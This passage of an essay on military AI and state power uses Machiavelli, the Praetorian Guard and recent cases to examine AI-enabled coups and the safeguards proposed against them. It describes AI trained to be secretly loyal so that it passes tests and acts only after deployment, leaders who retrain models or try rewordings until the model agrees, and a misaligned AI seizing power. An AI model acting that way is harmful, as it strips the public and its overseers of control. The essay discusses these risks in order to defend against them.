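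A state can also lose capability through the way it controls a model. One American official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is only one person's estimate, and some of those restrictions may have good security reasons. But if it is even roughly right, an army could lose more from clumsy deployment than from using a model that is a few months old.

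A white paper from the University of Surrey calls building a frontier model at home an "impossible task" for Britain. It recommends running other countries' frontier models locally, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch". This would keep most of the capability, but the vendor would have to agree to hand over the model's weights, and the vendor's government would have to allow it. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more hopeful that Britain can develop advanced military AI without giving up its autonomy or its American alliance.

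A state could also rent the best model and keep its own as a reserve. In the earlier invented example, renting made sense only if the chance of withdrawal was below 20 per cent, because losing the foreign model during a war cut the state's chance of winning from 70 per cent to 20. Now suppose the state keeps its own model installed and its staff in practice, so that the chance falls only to 50 per cent. With w again as the chance of withdrawal, the state's chance of winning is

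0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

If w is below 50 per cent, this is better than the 60 per cent the state would have with its own model alone. The reserve therefore makes renting reasonable in many more wars, although it doesn't help if the foreign model gets worse and nobody notices.

The state would have to pay for two systems, and its officers would have to spend some of their time using the worse one. They will be tempted to skip that practice in peacetime, when the better model is always available. If they do, the reserve may be no more use in an emergency than the garrison at Prato was.

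## Can machines owned by the state replace armed citizens?

A state that owned its military AI outright would not have to fear a vendor's refusal or another government's export order. Its forces would obey it, which was one reason Machiavelli wanted states to have their own arms. His other reason was that an armed people is hard to oppress. In *The Prince* he writes that Rome and Sparta stood for centuries "armed and free", and that the Swiss of his time were very well armed and very free.

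A ruler who needs his subjects to fight has to keep their goodwill. In chapter XIX of *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that Roman emperors had to satisfy their soldiers, even at the people's expense, because the soldiers were stronger, while most rulers of his own day had to satisfy the people. He made an exception for the Ottoman sultan, who kept 12,000 infantry and 15,000 cavalry around him and could put their friendship before his people's. A ruler with enough obedient machines might not have to satisfy anyone except the staff who maintain them.

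### Rome, Venice and the king of France

In the first book of *The Art of War*, Machiavelli has Cosimo report three examples that critics used against arming the people. The Romans lost their liberty through their own arms. The Venetians hired outsiders to avoid having to obey one of their own citizens. The king of France disarmed his people to command them more easily.

Fabrizio's best answer is that Venetian citizens had commanded fleets for centuries and none had used one to make himself tyrant, even though a fleet threatened a city in the sea more than an army on land would have. He concludes that bad institutions make tyrants, and that Venice, which had good ones, had no reason to fear its own citizens.

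Fabrizio's answer about France is much less convincing. He says that failing to train the people for war makes the kingdom weak, but the critics had said that the king accepted this weakness in return for obedience. Fabrizio assumes that obedience isn't worth being militarily weak. A king with a strong machine force could keep his people obedient without being weak, so Fabrizio's argument would give him no reason to arm anyone.

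Rome is the hardest case for Fabrizio, because its soldiers were citizens. He says that arms "given to them by laws and ordinances" never harm a city, and he blames Rome's later trouble on men who had made war their profession. But Julius Caesar held a lawful command in Gaul, and the law had armed his soldiers. When the Senate told him to give up his command in 49 BC, they followed him into Italy against the government. Fabrizio may be right that good institutions prevent this, but he does not explain what protects a city once its institutions have begun to fail.

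### The emperors' guard

Fabrizio also says that Octavian, later called Augustus, and then Tiberius disarmed the Roman people to rule more easily, and kept the same armies permanently on the frontiers. They thought even this was not enough to hold the people and the Senate in check, so they set up the Praetorian Guard in a camp beside the city walls. Its members became professional soldiers, and soon "they gave the Empire and took it away from anyone they wished".

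Fabrizio blames this system for the division and ruin of the empire. That is probably too much to attribute to one cause, but he is right about the guard's power. In AD 41 officers of the guard killed Caligula, and the guard made his uncle Claudius emperor. In 193 it killed Pertinax, who had reigned for less than three months, and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

The guardsmen were the state's own arms by the definition in *The Prince*, since most were citizens and the emperor paid them and appointed their commanders. The emperors had stopped depending on the people, but now depended on a few thousand men outside the walls.

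A ruler who replaced armed citizens with machines would not need a guard that could demand bonuses or choose emperors, but he would still depend on the people who build the machines, update them and hold their passwords. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, argues that robotic forces are moving the source of state power from citizens to the firms that make the robots. He doubts that a government could solve this by nationalising an AI company, because its staff might leave for another one. If he is right, the ruler would have to please engineers instead of guardsmen, and the rest of the population would gain no influence.

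### Coups without soldiers

The most detailed version of this worry is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. It starts from the fact that a coup has always needed many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to carry out the new ruler's orders, and if too many refuse, the coup fails. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle, and the report describes three ways someone might exploit this.

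1. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one leader.
2. The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to him or her. They would pass the armed forces' tests and act only after deployment.
3. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, until they were strong enough to take over.

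State ownership does nothing to prevent the first of these. It may even make it easier, since a leader with the weights and the staff to retrain a model can remove its refusals without asking a company. Secret loyalties would also remain a danger, though a government engineer might be the one who plants them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against helping with coups, to check their systems for secret loyalties, and to share the most capable ones among several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

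*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how the same check could weaken without a coup. A government has to avoid antagonising its police and soldiers, or badly harming the people they come from, because the police and soldiers could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Citizens can also revolt as a last resort. Automation could make soldiers less necessary, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. A ruler would then have less reason to listen to the public, even if he never broke a law.

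One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* is that a leader who relied on AI to seize power would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The leader would have to trust the AI with the coup and would have few people available to control it. Roman emperors had the same problem with the Praetorian Guard. This risk might deter a cautious usurper, but the public would lose its freedom whether the leader or the AI took power.

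Armed forces are not yet close to the situation the report describes. Severini writes that in December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi using ground robots and drones, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. But soldiers were piloting the machines and could have refused. Moving soldiers off the battlefield doesn't take away their power to refuse as long as the machines can't fight without them. Severini also reports that both sides in that war have used some fully autonomous drones, which can be used with fewer people's consent.

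### How often do soldiers refuse?

The argument depends on how much protection human soldiers give. The best recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Parsons (2025) recounts in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* that legislators and other citizens stood in the soldiers' way. Prosecutors say Yoon ordered the troops to break in and open fire if necessary. Some special forces soldiers withdrew instead, and a few bowed to the legislators in apology. But at least three generals seem to have helped plan the operation.

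Soldiers have often gone along with such plans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973 and ended 46 years of democratic rule. During the 17-year dictatorship that followed, human soldiers killed thousands of people and reportedly tortured tens of thousands. A government can also replace officers who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, so the Chinese authorities removed him and his army went in without him.

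Machiavelli's own militia was also a poor check on the government, since its men had no vote and it later served the Medici, who had overthrown the republic. Florence's leaders did fear a revolt, which suggests the weapons gave the men some power. But if machines had replaced the militia, its men would have lost much less political influence than citizens of the Roman republic would have lost if machines had replaced them.

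The human check is therefore unreliable, though it can still prevent a disaster. A would-be dictator can't know in advance which officers will refuse, and he takes a risk by asking them.

### Machines that refuse

Machines could in principle protect against a coup better than human officers, if they refused reliably enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten officers and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If ten copies of one model replaced them, with the same 20 per cent chance of refusing, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 80 per cent. If the model refused 95 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent, which is lower than with the officers.

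The difficulty is that a leader with a private copy of the model can keep trying. If each of 20 different wordings independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting the model to agree, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.95²⁰

or about 64 per cent. A general who asked his colonels 20 times would probably be under arrest before he finished. Training a model to refuse is therefore not enough. Someone outside the leader's control also has to see the refusals and be able to stop him from retraining the model.

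One proposal is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, 2025) sets it out at length. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), contrasts such AI with "AI henchmen", which are loyal only to the people they serve. It gives the example of a president who orders commandos to assassinate a rival. Human commandos have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but threatening a machine with prison would be useless. Suing the government afterwards may not help either, because officials often have legal immunity.

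Existing law doesn't cover this well. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes that they keep their own duty to obey the law. An AI system has no such duty because it is not a legal person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Congress could then refuse to fund AI for the government's coercive work unless tests showed that it followed the law.

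Seoul is a hard case for this proposal. Parsons notes that soldiers must obey orders unless the orders are patently illegal, and that South Korea's president may declare martial law in some circumstances. Yoon's declaration turned out not to meet all the requirements, but an ordinary soldier couldn't have known that on the night. A machine that refused only clearly illegal orders might have carried on into the assembly building. It might have checked the constitution faster than any soldier could, but it would have needed true information about what was happening. The soldiers could see legislators in front of them, but a president could tell a machine that terrorists had taken the assembly.

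Parsons thinks soldiers should refuse to attack the basic structures of democracy even when the order is not plainly illegal. His critics worry that this would lead to praetorianism, in which the armed forces decide whether the government deserves obedience. He answers that soldiers should only refuse, without interfering, and should accept punishment for it. Engineers could train a machine to refuse and do nothing more, but they can't reproduce a soldier's acceptance of punishment. This matters because a soldier's willingness to be punished is some evidence of sincerity, and the prospect of punishment discourages frivolous refusals.

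### Who writes the terms?

At present, AI companies write most of the rules about what their models refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, and that Claude should think of itself as one or more of these "many hands". It should refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

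These questions are sensible and would catch some cases that a strict test of legality would miss. But Anthropic also warns that Claude often lacks context, can't always verify what people tell it, and may repeat one mistake across many conversations. Anthropic reserves the absolute prohibition for flagrant cases. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the document may not describe how Claude Gov would behave.

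A company's terms also lack public authority, however good they are. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling the document a constitution obscures who has power over the model and who is accountable for it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to the comparison with a soldier, because people usually reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments. This objection matters less for preventing a coup, since a model's refusal can stop one whether or not the model has a conscience.

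Governments are unlikely to let companies decide what military AI will refuse to do. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises an argument by the technology writer Ben Thompson that, if AI is as powerful as its developers say, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" fits that prediction. But if the executive decides instead, the person most able to attempt a coup sets the limits. A legislature has a better claim to set them, and courts to interpret them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that a law setting such limits might conflict with the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, which would weaken it as a safeguard against presidents.

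### Substitutes for the armed citizen

Florence divided control of its militia between two committees. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, which also published the report on coups, suggests dividing control of machines in a similar way, by limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. It also proposes geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places, comprehensive logs of what government AI does, and automatic flagging of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees.

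These rules would slow an army down, which could be dangerous against a foreign enemy. The delay would do much less harm at home, where a government rarely has a good reason to send armed machines to its own parliament within seconds. Geofencing resembles the Roman rule that a general gave up his military command when he entered the city. Caesar's soldiers helped him ignore such limits, and a leader's engineers could help him remove a geofence, so the people who control it should not report to him.

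The United States has relied mainly on the Pentagon's own rules. Forethought points out that only a department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could rescind it at any time. Congress began to act in 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong limits in the bill.

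A law is harder to rescind than a directive, but a leader attempting a coup would already be willing to break it. A legislature therefore also needs some practical power over the machines. From 1689 the English Parliament kept some control over the army by making the law on military discipline expire, usually after a year, unless Parliament renewed it. A modern legislature could similarly require autonomous weapons to need authorisation codes that expire unless it renews them. This would work only if people independent of the executive held the codes, and if nobody could remove the code check without rebuilding the weapons.

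The last substitute is to keep people in posts where their refusal would stop the machines, such as arming and fueling the weapons or holding the codes. These people have more power to prevent a coup than an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour and has no time to consider any of them. Severini expects soldiers to move from fighting into maintenance, which would leave them some of that power unless machines took over maintenance too.

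*Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned war, argues that a war for national survival between evenly matched powers would still demand large numbers of soldiers, whatever planners now expect from drones. But a coup needs far fewer. The Praetorian Guard was a few thousand men in an army of roughly 300,000, and it could choose emperors because it was at Rome. A state that kept a million soldiers for a major war could still be in danger from a small automated force near its capital, so people are most needed in the posts that control that force.

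Rival states also have a reason to want such people in each other's armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems could allow the kind of disobedience that helped prevent one. It suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than officers it distrusts. Two governments could agree on this without sharing any view about democracy, but they would have trouble verifying it, since a launch approved by an officer looks the same from abroad as one approved by a program.
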